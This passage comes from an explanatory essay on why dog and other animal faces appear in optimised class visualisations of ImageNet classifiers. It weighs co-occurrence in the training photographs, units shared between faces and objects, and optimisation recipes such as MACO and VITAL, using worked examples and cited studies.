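The DeepDream objective makes this suggestion more precise, because it sums the squares of the activations. Suppose a patch of dog texture activates 50 dog-related units to a level of 2 each. It adds 50 × 2² = 200 to the objective, while a patch of saxophone that activates one unit to the same level adds 4. Dogs can therefore dominate the image even if the network doesn't have a disproportionate number of dog-related units, because one texture activates many of them at once.

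Unlike DeepDream, a class objective gives each unit a positive or negative weight. Many of the dog channels' weights for "hammer" are likely to be negative, so the effects of fifty such channels could largely cancel out or lower the logit. DeepDream images show only how readily dog textures grow when the objective does not penalise them.

Changing the training photographs changes what DeepDream produces. Mordvintsev and colleagues ran it from pure noise on a GoogLeNet trained on Places205, an MIT collection of photographs of places, and the images filled with architectural patterns. Hertzmann shows images from networks trained on places and on cars, and contrasts them with the dogs that the usual version produces. The Places205 comparison is more useful because it keeps the type of network the same. If the network's design or the DeepDream procedure were enough to produce animals, they should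 have appeared there too.

The starting picture also affects what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that, even with the original network, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. If the network had a face subnetwork that almost any picture could activate, faces should have appeared in the rocks as well.

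Capacity explains why a classifier has detailed animal textures available, but not why the optimiser would use them in an image of a hammer. That requires another explanation as well. Training on thousands of dogs might produce a dominant face subnetwork, for instance, or the dog units might also respond to parts of objects. Class visualisations from the Places205 network could test capacity directly. If capacity matters, the image for "kitchen" should contain stray arches or windows and no snouts. A closer comparison would be to train the same type of network on the contest's 2011 class list, from before the organisers added the 90 breeds.

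### How a face becomes evidence for an object

The arms in the dumbbell images, described earlier, are the clearest published case of co-occurrence in a class visualisation. Nobody labelled the arms, but if weightlifters hold the dumbbells in most of the training photographs, an arm is a good clue to the class. Mordvintsev and colleagues only guessed at this cause and did not count the arms in the photographs.

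ImageNet's labelling process allowed this sort of content. Its makers searched the web for the name of a class, then asked workers whether each picture contained that object, with instructions to ignore clutter. Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 of the photographs and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. For example, the pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, often appears with a military uniform. People tend to pick the uniform as the main object, but networks still predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the networks have learned to treat a uniform as a sign of the helmet.

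*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), another relabelling study, found that about 29 per cent of the pictures contain several objects or have several equally good labels. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk.

Human faces are even more common in some classes. Only three classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but Yang and colleagues found 106 classes in which more than half the photographs contain a human face, and 216 in which more than a quarter do. The share ranges from 97.5 per cent for "bridegroom" to 0.1 per cent for "rock beauty", a tropical fish.

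Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what a classifier could learn from such figures. Suppose that it has learned how often faces appear in each class, and that it treats a face as independent of its other evidence. A face in the picture then changes the logit of class c, compared with that of class d, by

ln [ P(face | c) / P(face | d) ]

where P(face | c) is the share of photographs in class c that contain a face. The table applies this to Yang and colleagues' figures. The last column compares each kind of class with a class at the overall average of 17 per cent.

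| Kind of class | Number of classes | Photographs with a human face | Change in logit from a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 49 | 58.9% | +1.2 |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 47.6% | +1.0 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 44 | 35.3% | +0.7 |
| Insects | 27 | 1.8% | −2.2 |
| Birds | 59 | 1.7% | −2.3 |

A real network will not match these numbers. A face usually appears with hands and shoulders that carry much of the same information, so the network may give the face itself less weight. But if a classifier uses faces as evidence at all, a human face should still raise its score for trombone and lower its score for dragonfly.

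The same reasoning sets a limit for dogs. Suppose a dog's face appears in every photograph in 120 dog classes and in 0.5 per cent of the photographs in each of the other 880 classes. Because a channel's weights average roughly zero over the classes, a dog's face raises a class's logit only if ln P(face | c) is above the average over all classes. That average is 0.12 × ln 1 + 0.88 × ln 0.005, or about −4.7, which corresponds to a share of just under 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of soccer-ball photographs include a dog, a dog's face adds about 1.7 to the soccer-ball logit. It lowers the hammer logit by about 0.6 if hammer photographs have the typical share of 0.5 per cent.

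These shares are invented, because Yang and colleagues counted only human faces. The labels released by Tsipras and colleagues could give a first estimate. They cover only ten photographs per class, too few to measure a share of 1 per cent in any one class, but the 602 non-animal classes together have about 6,000 photographs. That would be enough to show roughly how common dogs are in pictures of other things.

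### What blurring the faces changed

When Yang and colleagues blurred human faces, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the top-ranked label and 0.4 points for the top five. The 1-point ceiling mentioned earlier applies to the top five. When they covered the faces completely, accuracy for the top-ranked label fell by 1.2 points in two of the VGG networks.

The effect of blurring varied widely between classes. Top-five accuracy fell by 0.3 points where blurring affected less than 1 per cent of the picture, and by 4 points where it affected 8 per cent or more. Harmonicas lost 8.9 points, masks 8.7 and snorkels 6.0. People wear or hold all three against the face, and in the photographs faces cover 25 to 31 per cent of the objects' area.

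Blurring a face that overlaps a harmonica also blurs the harmonica, so some of the harmonica's 8.9-point loss must come from damage to the object rather than from losing the face as evidence.

The small losses elsewhere have the opposite problem, because the networks trained on blurred pictures could learn to use other clues, such as hands on a guitar, in place of the face. A small loss therefore means that a network can do without faces, but an ordinary network may still use them. A better test for class visualisation would be to train a network on the original photographs, blur the faces in its test pictures, and measure how its logits change.

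### How much classifiers rely on incidental features

Image classifiers commonly rely on incidental features, which often appear with an object but are not part of it. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black, white or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. They also removed the objects, filled the gaps with software, and showed the networks only the backgrounds. Six representative networks still chose the right class 13.3 per cent of the time on average, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing. About a quarter of the wrong answers on these background pictures were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

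*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) explains why incidental features matter for an image made by optimisation. Many classifiers, including ResNet-18, average their final channels over the picture before calculating the logits. Because this calculation is linear, the logit for a class equals the average of that class's scores at each position. If the network has learned to treat eyes as evidence for "trombone", an eye in the corner can therefore raise the trombone logit even if it doesn't touch the trombone or make sense beside it.

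Karjauv then covered the labelled object in each test photograph and looked at the scores for the positions around it. Across five classifiers, the correct class still came first at one or more of these positions in 24.6 to 37.9 per cent of the photographs. For ResNet-50 the figure was 28.7 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent with the object uncovered. So most of this network's correct background results do not depend on the object being visible. However, the scores only roughly reflect their own positions. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of image retrieval, points out that each position in the deep layers of a convolutional network draws on much of the picture.

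Neither study identifies the features involved. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for them in the final channels of a ResNet-50. For each of 232 classes, they took the five channels that contributed most to the logit and asked workers whether each channel responded to the object or to something incidental. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 channels incidental, and 93 classes had at least one such channel. For "band aid", the incidental feature was fingers. These proportions may not hold for all 1,000 classes, because Singla and Feizi chose classes with very high or very low accuracy.

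The study closest to class visualisation is *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022). They used a robust network, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels, because it gives clearer optimised images. They split each class's logit into components, each capturing one way the class's training photographs vary. Then they optimised a plain grey image to raise a single component. For one component of "hummingbird", the resulting image shows a bird feeder and no hummingbird.

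One researcher went through the ten most promising components of every class and marked 337 as incidental. A second person checked them and removed the disputed ones, leaving 322 incidental features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed a selection of these with real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, classified pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. So an optimised image can be full of something other than the object, and this can reflect how the network really classifies photographs.

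This can happen even when a feature is missing from most of the photographs. A feeder is clearly visible in only 15 per cent of the hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15 per cent, but feeders appear in no other class, so a picture with one is almost certainly of a hummingbird. Human faces appear in a much larger share of the photographs of musical instruments, but they also appear in hundreds of other classes. By the formula above, a face is therefore much weaker evidence for a trombone than a feeder is for a hummingbird.

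Incidental features seem to come mainly from the photographs and labels. Neuhaus and colleagues scored each network by how often it ranks a real picture of a class above a picture with only the incidental feature, where 1 is perfect. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 0.910 when training began with a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it includes only pictures that had already misled at least two of four networks. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that earlier work also found that the training data mattered more than the training method.

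None of this work has found an animal's face among the incidental features of an object. The seven classes that Neuhaus and colleagues discuss in most detail involve bird feeders and red flowers, graffiti, plants, water jets, flags, riverside houses and shop fronts. Someone could check the rest of the 322 features for faces in an afternoon, which would be the quickest available test of co-occurrence.

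### Which faces co-occurrence could explain

Co-occurrence could well explain a human face in an image for a wig, a trombone or a snorkel. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) includes snorkels among the examples it takes from Hard-ImageNet, a set of pictures with small objects and strong context, to test whether a network relies on the surroundings. Animal faces would be unsurprising for dogsleds, oxcarts and muzzles, and perhaps for soft furnishings and balls if pets often appear with them. Co-occurrence is a poor explanation for a snout in a castle, a potpie or a washing machine, unless those photographs contain many more animals than one would guess. If faces appear in the visualisations of hundreds of object classes, co-occurrence can't be the main cause.

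The figures for human faces do not apply to animal faces. A learned association between harmonicas and the people behind them would explain why a network raises the harmonica logit for human eyes and skin, but not for fur and a wet nose. The network also has to distinguish human faces from animal faces, because a snout is strong evidence for one of 130 dog classes.

Human faces in the training pictures could still lead indirectly to animal faces in the visualisations. Yang and colleagues began their search for human faces with Amazon's face-detection software and checked its mistakes by hand. It reported 32 human faces that weren't there in 50 photographs of gorillas, 20 in 50 of Bernese mountain dogs and 12 in 50 of Irish setters. If even a purpose-built face detector responds to a dog's head, a face unit in an object classifier may do so too. The AlexNet channel that preferred human faces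 did respond to a cat and to lions. An optimiser that activates such a unit to increase the "harmonica" score could therefore draw a muzzle, especially in a network with many more detectors for the details of dogs than for those of people.

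## The case that faces and objects share units

Some face units also respond to dogs' heads, but other units respond to things with much less in common. One channel in Yosinski and colleagues' network, for example, prefers dog faces but also responds to flowers. If a unit like that adds to an object class's logit, the optimiser can raise the logit by drawing a face, even if the network has no separate face subnetwork and the object's training photographs contain no faces.

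### One unit for cat faces and car fronts

The best-known example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. Two more layers, mixed5a and mixed5b, lie between it and the class scores. *Feature Visualization* shows several images optimised for this unit, using the added term that rewards differences between them, and the images contain cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues report that cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars activate the unit. They call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of picture.

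Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit detects something cats and cars share, because its optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and no subtle feature common to all three. The idea has some plausibility because two headlights above a grille look a little like a face.

Suppose that unit 55 raises the logit for "sports car". A cat's face would then raise that logit through this unit as much as a bonnet would. Other units distinguish the two, since wheel detectors add to the logit only for the car, and detectors for cats' eyes may well lower it. A cat's face will therefore appear in the visualisation only if it adds more to the logit through unit 55 than it loses through the other units. Neither source traces unit 55 to the class scores, so we don't know whether any car class depends on it.

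A unit can also respond to both faces and objects simply because they have similar textures. A single image optimised for unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows two eyes and some downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. But when *Feature Visualization* adds the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes. The photographs that activate the unit suggest that it mostly detects the texture of fur, and they include a spoon with a similar colour and texture. If ImageNet-1k's wooden spoon class uses unit 143, its visualisation could contain a dog's eyes even though the unit helps to recognise spoons only by their texture.

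If faces appear because the object resembles the animal in some way, as with the spoon, we would expect them mainly in classes with fur-like textures. Unit 55, however, could pair a face with almost anything.

### Why one unit carries several features

One proposed cause of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property the network detects, such as a floppy ear or a wheel. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.

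The activations of n units define a point in n-dimensional space, and each feature has a direction in that space. Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more than n features if their directions overlap slightly.

When features overlap, they interfere with each other, so a strong feature slightly changes the readings for others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains that the benefit of overlap can outweigh this interference when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and when the network's non-linear steps can remove small errors. An image classifier plausibly meets both conditions, since most photographs contain neither a dog nor a car, and many networks set negative values to zero after each layer.

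However, a correction that works on photographs may fail on optimised images. In an invented example, suppose a car detector measures the activation along the car direction, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. The dog direction overlaps the car direction by 0.1. If a photograph activates the dog feature with strength 5, this adds 0.5 along the car direction, and the detector outputs 0. If an optimised image activates the dog feature with strength 30, this adds 3, and the detector outputs 2. An actual car needs a strength of only 3 to produce the same output, so drawing dogs is worthwhile only if the dog feature is more than ten times as easy to strengthen.

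Olah and colleagues found dogs and cars sharing units in InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects only cars, responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is instead spread over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still recover the dog feature as long as dogs and cars don't appear together. An optimiser can put a snout beside a wheel, producing combinations that the network never had to separate in training.

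This is more direct evidence for sharing than unit 55, because it shows the car feature passing into dog units. However, the evidence does not extend to the logits.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it as related to but distinct from polysemanticity, and as a possible cause of some polysemantic units. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that random starting weights can make features collide in one unit even when there are enough units for all of them. If chance collisions put faces in the images of objects, retraining the network from new random weights should change which objects' images contain faces.

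If superposition saves units by combining things that rarely appear together, the faces should turn up in classes whose photographs contain few animals. Co-occurrence predicts the opposite. Counting the dogs in the photographs of each affected class would help decide between the two explanations.

One difficulty for the sharing explanation is that dog faces are very useful to an ImageNet classifier. In toy models that the same survey describes, the features that most reduce the network's errors get their own dimensions, while less important ones share dimensions or aren't represented. By that reasoning, dog faces should be among the last features to share units. InceptionV1 seems to have both detectors fairly specific to dogs' heads and dog units that also respond to cars.

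The second difficulty is that if unit 55 can put a cat's face in the image of a car, it can also put part of a car in the image of a cat. Sharing alone doesn't explain why animal parts would often appear in images of objects while object parts rarely appear in images of animals. If this happens, something else must favour the faces, such as the shared units responding much more strongly to them.

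It is also unclear how common sharing is. Zhao and colleagues come closest to a count, finding that fewer than 10 per cent of units correlated with both faces and objects. But if 15 per cent of units correlated with faces and 25 per cent with objects, independently of each other, about 4 per cent would correlate with both by chance. Because their figure is only an upper bound, it doesn't establish that sharing is more common than that.

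### Why an optimised image shows only one kind of input

A single class visualisation is a poor way to find out whether a unit is shared. The optimiser starts from one image and keeps strengthening whatever already helps, so it usually produces one strong example even if the unit responds strongly to several kinds of input.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these different kinds of input "facets" and describe a way to show them separately. For a class such as "bell pepper", they feed about 1,300 training photographs through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations each one produces in the layer before the class scores. They compress these activations to two dimensions, so that similar photographs lie close together, and group the photographs into ten clusters. Then they average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and start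 a separate optimisation from each average.

The results show red, green and yellow peppers, alone or in groups. The images for "grocery store" include rows of produce, a cashier and the front of the shop. CaffeNet labels some of them as "custard apple" or "fig" more confidently than as "grocery store".

In the earlier *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), Wei, Zhou and colleagues instead switched off different sets of units in the layers before the class scores and optimised images for the same class. Different sets produced different poses, species and layouts, while a new random starting image had less effect on the style. With all the units on, the images mixed object parts in different styles. When they optimised images region by region, the "terrier" class produced dogs' heads everywhere, whereas "monastery" produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors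 at the bottom. This suggests that a dog's head raises the terrier logit almost wherever it is, but it doesn't show whether a head also raises the logits of object classes.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested starting images that lay between two facets. They made eight blends of two photographs from different clusters of the same class and optimised from each blend. For "ostrich", one photograph showed large heads against the sky and the other showed ostriches on a grassy plain. The results usually resembled one facet or the other, not a combination. For peppers, runs that started from a stuffed or cut pepper seemed to produce a whole one.

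If a class visualisation shows no face, faces may still activate the class, because a run from another starting point might produce one. Even a visualisation full of faces doesn't prove that the class depends mainly on them.

Two of their object classes produced animals. One facet of "bow tie" shows cats wearing bow ties, which is the closest published example here of an animal's face in an image optimised for an object. But the training photographs include cats in bow ties, and the run started from an average of such photographs, so the face didn't emerge from noise. In the "fishing reel" class, runs that started from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish instead of reels. Adding an animal to an image can evidently raise an object's logit, but the training photographs again provide a simple explanation, since they often show reels beside fish.

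The hidden layers offer better evidence for sharing. Nguyen and colleagues applied their method to units in CaffeNet's two fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from the whole preceding layer. One unit responded to photographs of things as different as dogs, photocopiers and trucks. When they optimised an image for this unit, they got a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, whether they started from a photocopier or a truck. If the "photocopier" class draws on a unit like this, its visualisation could contain a dog just because the unit also responds to dogs.

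But this unit may not be a true mixture. For a similar unit, whose visualisation looks something like a turtle in goggles, they used two methods that trace activation back to the pixels. One gave results too noisy to interpret. The other highlighted the outlines of turtles and divers, but also of a bell, human heads and car wheels, so the unit might respond to a rounded shape they share. They concluded that they couldn't tell what it detects. The result may also not carry over to networks such as ResNet-18, which have no hidden fully connected layers.

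The class units behaved differently. The "ostrich" unit responded strongly to some photographs of other animals, but a run that started from an average image of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes still produced ostriches. So the optimiser doesn't simply keep any animal it starts with.

### How a small weight can produce a large face

Suppose that a face does appear and that it really raises the logit. The class may still hardly depend on faces when the network classifies photographs. As an invented example, take an "umbrella" logit with two terms:

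z = 0.5 × (rib unit) + 0.05 × (face unit)

The rib unit detects the ribs of an umbrella. The face unit is called that because it responds most strongly to faces, but it also responds weakly to the curved panels between the ribs. That weak response could be enough for training to give the unit a small positive weight.

| | Rib unit | Adds to logit | Face unit | Adds to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
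| Photographs of umbrellas | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Highest value under optimisation | 6 | 3.0 | 80 | 4.0 |

On photographs, the face unit supplies 0.025 of the logit's 2.025, about 1 per cent. Under optimisation it can supply 4.0, compared with 3.0 from the ribs. Where a patch of the image has room for only a face or ribs, the optimiser raises the logit more by drawing the face. If there is room for both, the logit reaches 7.0, and switching off the face unit would remove more than half of it.

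So the face unit dominates the optimised image by weight but is almost irrelevant in photographs. A face can be prominent in a class visualisation without being important in ordinary classification.

The result depends on the value of 80. To match the ribs, the face unit has to reach at least 60, which is 120 times its activation on photographs of umbrellas. It has more room to rise than the rib unit because those photographs activate it only weakly, but it may not be able to rise that far. A researcher could measure this by optimising an image for each final channel with the same recipe and comparing the highest activations. If face channels reach no higher than object channels, a face unit with such a small weight could not match the ribs.

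The same arithmetic would apply if the face unit belonged to a separate face subnetwork. If the unit is shared, however, its weight is positive because it also responds weakly to umbrellas. Photographs of umbrellas without people or animals would show whether it does.

### Body neurons that respond to objects

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because parts of the primate brain contain neurons that respond more strongly on average to faces or bodies than to objects, yet some objects activate them too. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) recorded from body-selective regions in macaques while the animals looked at 475 images of a computer-generated monkey. They fitted a weighted sum of ResNet-50 features to predict the response of each recording channel.

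They then used these models, which had been fitted without any objects, to predict the responses to objects. The predictions had a significant positive correlation with the recordings in 93.7 per cent of channels in the posterior region and 95.3 per cent in the anterior region. The shared features were often body parts. Some objects with long extensions activated channels that preferred arms or shoulders, and some stubby objects matched crouching monkeys. This is more like the example of the spoon that resembles fur than the example of the unit that responds to cats and cars.

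A significant correlation can still be weak, and some objects that strongly activated a channel shared no visible features with its preferred bodies. Each channel also records several neurons, so part of the apparent sharing could come from neighbouring neurons with different preferences.

The features in these models came from a version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The predictions could carry over from bodies to objects only if some of those features respond to both, so the study is indirect evidence of sharing in a classifier, though for bodies rather than faces. The evidence on the brain's face neurons is mixed. Lappe and colleagues cite one study that predicted these neurons' responses to faces using models fitted only to non-face images, and another that challenges the idea of a common code for faces and objects.

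### Splitting mixed units with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can read every unit and weight in a classifier, but polysemantic units make the weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight from a face unit to "hammer" may therefore have nothing to do with faces.

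A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such meanings. It is a second network, trained on the activations of one layer of the first, and it rewrites those activations as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the image, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is its strength. There are more features than units, but only a few have a strength above zero for any given input. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable thing.

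In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to five early layers of that network. One unit that detects boundaries, and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a detector for the edges of fur. Another unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the pressure towards sparsity, this third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, so how cleanly a unit splits depends partly on the settings.

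The fur result is slight evidence of a separation between animals and objects, but it concerns edges of fur, not faces. Gorton presents selected examples rather than a systematic survey, and does not test whether faces and objects separate.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) moved on to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, where the animal features are more developed. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as units, and only 32 features could be active at once. In mixed4b, Bozoukov found features for animals that face left and right, which feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The pattern resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced through individual units, and it gives some support to the idea of a connected face subnetwork. However,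 the main text describes the mixed4c feature as one for animals near the bottom of the picture, so its label is uncertain.

Bozoukov also reports that animal features are concentrated in one branch of each layer from mixed4b to mixed4e, the one with 5 by 5 filters. In mixed4a, the same branch specialises in complex geometric shapes. A face subnetwork confined to one branch would be easier to isolate. But only about 40 per cent of the mixed4c feature's norm, or length, lies in this branch. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, so a direction spread evenly over the layer would have √(64/512), or about 35 per cent, of its length there. If he used the ordinary Euclidean length, this feature is barely concentrated in the branch. Most of it lies in the other branches, where it could share many units with objects.

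His autoencoders cover the layer that contains unit 55, but he doesn't report whether they separate the unit's response to cats from its response to cars. Later work has applied the method to other models. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final features of an aircraft classifier. That layer is suitable for studying class scores, but a study of faces would need different photographs. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) also apply the method to vision in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*.

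The most useful layer for class visualisation would be mixed5b, the last before the class scores. Bozoukov credits a preliminary study by Gorton with finding interpretable features in polysemantic units there. Because the logit is a weighted sum of this layer's averages, the contribution of feature i is simply

f̄ᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

where f̄ᵢ is the feature's average strength over the image and w is the list of weights for the class. A researcher could compute this for every feature in an image optimised for "sports car", apart from a small error where the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. If a feature for cat faces made a large contribution, the face would be helping to raise the logit, even if no single unit responded only to faces.

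Even if faces and objects share units, a classifier could still have a dominant face subnetwork. The subnetwork could consist of connected face directions that run through units also used for cars and spoons, which would explain why the units look mixed. Whether it counts as dominant would depend on the strength and reach of those directions.

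## The case that the optimisation recipe produces the faces

The first three explanations attribute the faces to the network or its training photographs. The fourth attributes them to the recipe, which is everything about a run except the network and the class: the starting image, the regulariser, the random alterations, the way the program stores the image and the number of steps. If the recipe is responsible, changing it should add or remove faces while the network and the class stay the same.

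The recipe can't produce faces alone. Optimisation produces a detailed snout only if something in the network responds to snouts, and DeepDream images from the GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places were filled with architecture instead. On this explanation, many different images give a class a high logit, some of them contain faces, and the recipe determines which one the optimiser reaches.

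### Choosing among high-scoring images

The images with the highest logits are mostly noise. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The recognisable class visualisations that people publish therefore come from a recipe that accepts a lower logit in exchange for a more natural-looking image.

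*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off on FlexiViT, a classifier that processes a picture as a set of patches. With the paper's full method, the logit was about 5.1. It rose to 8.2 without the random cropping, and to 11.7 without the random noise as well. As the logit rose, the images' features inside the network moved further from those of real photographs of the class. Removing the random alterations from an older recipe raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4. A published image may therefore have less than half the logit the network can reach, and a face in it might not appear in images with higher logits.

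The random alterations may favour eyes in particular. With them, the optimiser looks for the image with the highest average logit over all the alterations τ:

x* = argmax over x of E[ z(τ(x)) ]

An eye is roughly a dark disc inside a lighter ring, so it looks much the same at any angle, unlike the handle of a hammer. In an invented example, a handle adds 3 to the hammer logit when upright but only 1 on average over all rotations, while an eye adds 1.5 at every angle. The optimiser then gains more from the handle without rotation but more from the eye with full rotation. This explanation is a conjecture, but a researcher could test it by repeating the same runs without rotation.

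Some evidence suggests that the alterations matter a great deal. When Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues switched off the standard set of shifts, rotations and rescalings in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), the images changed substantially. They don't report whether any faces appeared or disappeared.

The program can also store the image in different ways. It may adjust the pixel values directly, or it may adjust another list of numbers u and compute the pixels from it as x = Au, where A is a fixed matrix. A plain gradient step on u changes the pixels by

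Δx = ε A Aᵀ ∂z/∂x

where ε is the step size. Each image still has the same logit as before, but the optimiser now moves in a different direction. If A multiplies a broad pattern by 10 and a fine one by 1, the broad pattern grows 100 times as fast for the same gradient. *Feature Visualization* uses a scheme of this kind and points out that it leaves the peaks where they were but can change which peak a run climbs. Whether this happens in practice is hard to tell, because ordinary runs keep improving slowly as the number of steps grows, and the scheme may simply speed them up.

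Even the number of optimisation steps is partly a matter of taste. For one set of illustrations, Geirhos and colleagues stopped three runs after 6 or 32 steps and three others after 512, based on what looked best, and they say there is no principled way to choose. If faces develop late in a run, stopping early would prevent them from appearing.

### A term that can add eyes

The nearest thing to direct evidence for the recipe explanation is the remark in *Feature Visualization*, mentioned earlier, that a term rewarding diversity can make unrelated eyes appear. For each of the images optimised together, the program computes a table with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

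G_ij = Σ a_i(p) a_j(p), summed over the positions p

a_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, so an entry in an image's table is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term penalises each pair of images whose tables are similar.

The diversity term rewards any change in which channels are active together, even if the change doesn't increase the target unit's activation. An eye probably activates a group of channels at one spot, so adding an eye to one image would be an easy way to make its pattern of co-active channels differ from those of the other images.

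So a recipe can add eyes that the target does not need. But the remark is brief and gives no count, and the usual recipes for class visualisation have no diversity term. For the fur unit described earlier, the diversity term instead removed the eyes from some of its images.

### MACO

If the recipe matters this much, a better one might remove whatever the class does not need. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, starts from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets its position. The older recipe in *Feature Visualization* optimises both. Fel and colleagues found that, on a vision transformer, this older recipe gave the fine waves much more energy than they have in photographs.

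MACO fixes the magnitudes and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹( r e^(iφ) )

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, φ is the list of phases, and r is the list of magnitudes, which Fel and colleagues set to the average over the ImageNet photographs. The program has no separate penalty to tune, and the only random alterations it needs are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

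Average magnitudes contain very little information about particular objects, so MACO does not build faces into the image. But it fixes the total contrast, because the sum of the squared magnitudes determines the sum of the squared pixel values. The optimiser cannot reduce this contrast, so if a hammer occupies only part of the frame, the rest may fill with textures that add little to the logit.

Fel and colleagues deal with such areas by averaging the pixel gradients over the whole run and making the parts with small gradients transparent. This could help identify stray faces, since a face in a transparent area is probably left over. A face in an opaque area is at least where the pixels affected the logit during the run.

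Fel and colleagues tested MACO on three networks, making images for 500 ImageNet classes with each. They measured how far the images were from real photographs of the class, with lower scores being better. MACO scored 1,097 to 1,473, and the older Fourier recipe scored 1,815 to 1,837. They also showed the images to six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, these classifiers chose the intended class 82 to 97 per cent of the time with MACO and 20 to 64 per cent with the older recipe. MACO images evidently contain more features that other networks also associate with the class. But none of these measures counts stray content, and they warn that an image may have to look less natural to reveal an incidental feature on which the network relies.

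### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose internal activations resemble those of 50 training photographs of the class, instead of maximising the logit.

For each channel in several layers, the program sorts the image's activations from all positions. It does the same for the photographs and averages their sorted lists. It then changes the image so that its largest activation approaches the largest in the averaged list, its second largest approaches the second largest, and so on. For example, suppose that a channel has the activations 0, 3, 1 and 8 at four positions, and that the averaged list from the photographs is 0, 0, 1 and 4. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 1, 0 and 4. The strongest activation stays in the same place but is halved, and the weaker ones shrink proportionally more.

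VITAL prevents the repetition common in other class visualisations by pushing each channel towards the activations it has in photographs of the class. If photographs of hammers activate an eye channel at almost no position, VITAL pushes that channel towards zero everywhere in the image, even if eyes would raise the hammer logit. If the photographs often contain faces, it pushes the face channels up, even if the class score hardly depends on them. Because VITAL reproduces the content of the photographs in this way, a hammer image without a face would be weak evidence about whether faces can raise the hammer logit, and a face in a trombone image might only reflect how often trombone photographs include the player.

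Görgün and colleagues compared methods on several networks, and the table gives their results for ResNet-50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the logit and also uses statistics of the network's features. CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and their captions, provides an independent check. FID measures how much the images as a group differ from photographs, so lower is better.

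| Images | ResNet-50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly | – | 69.1% | – |

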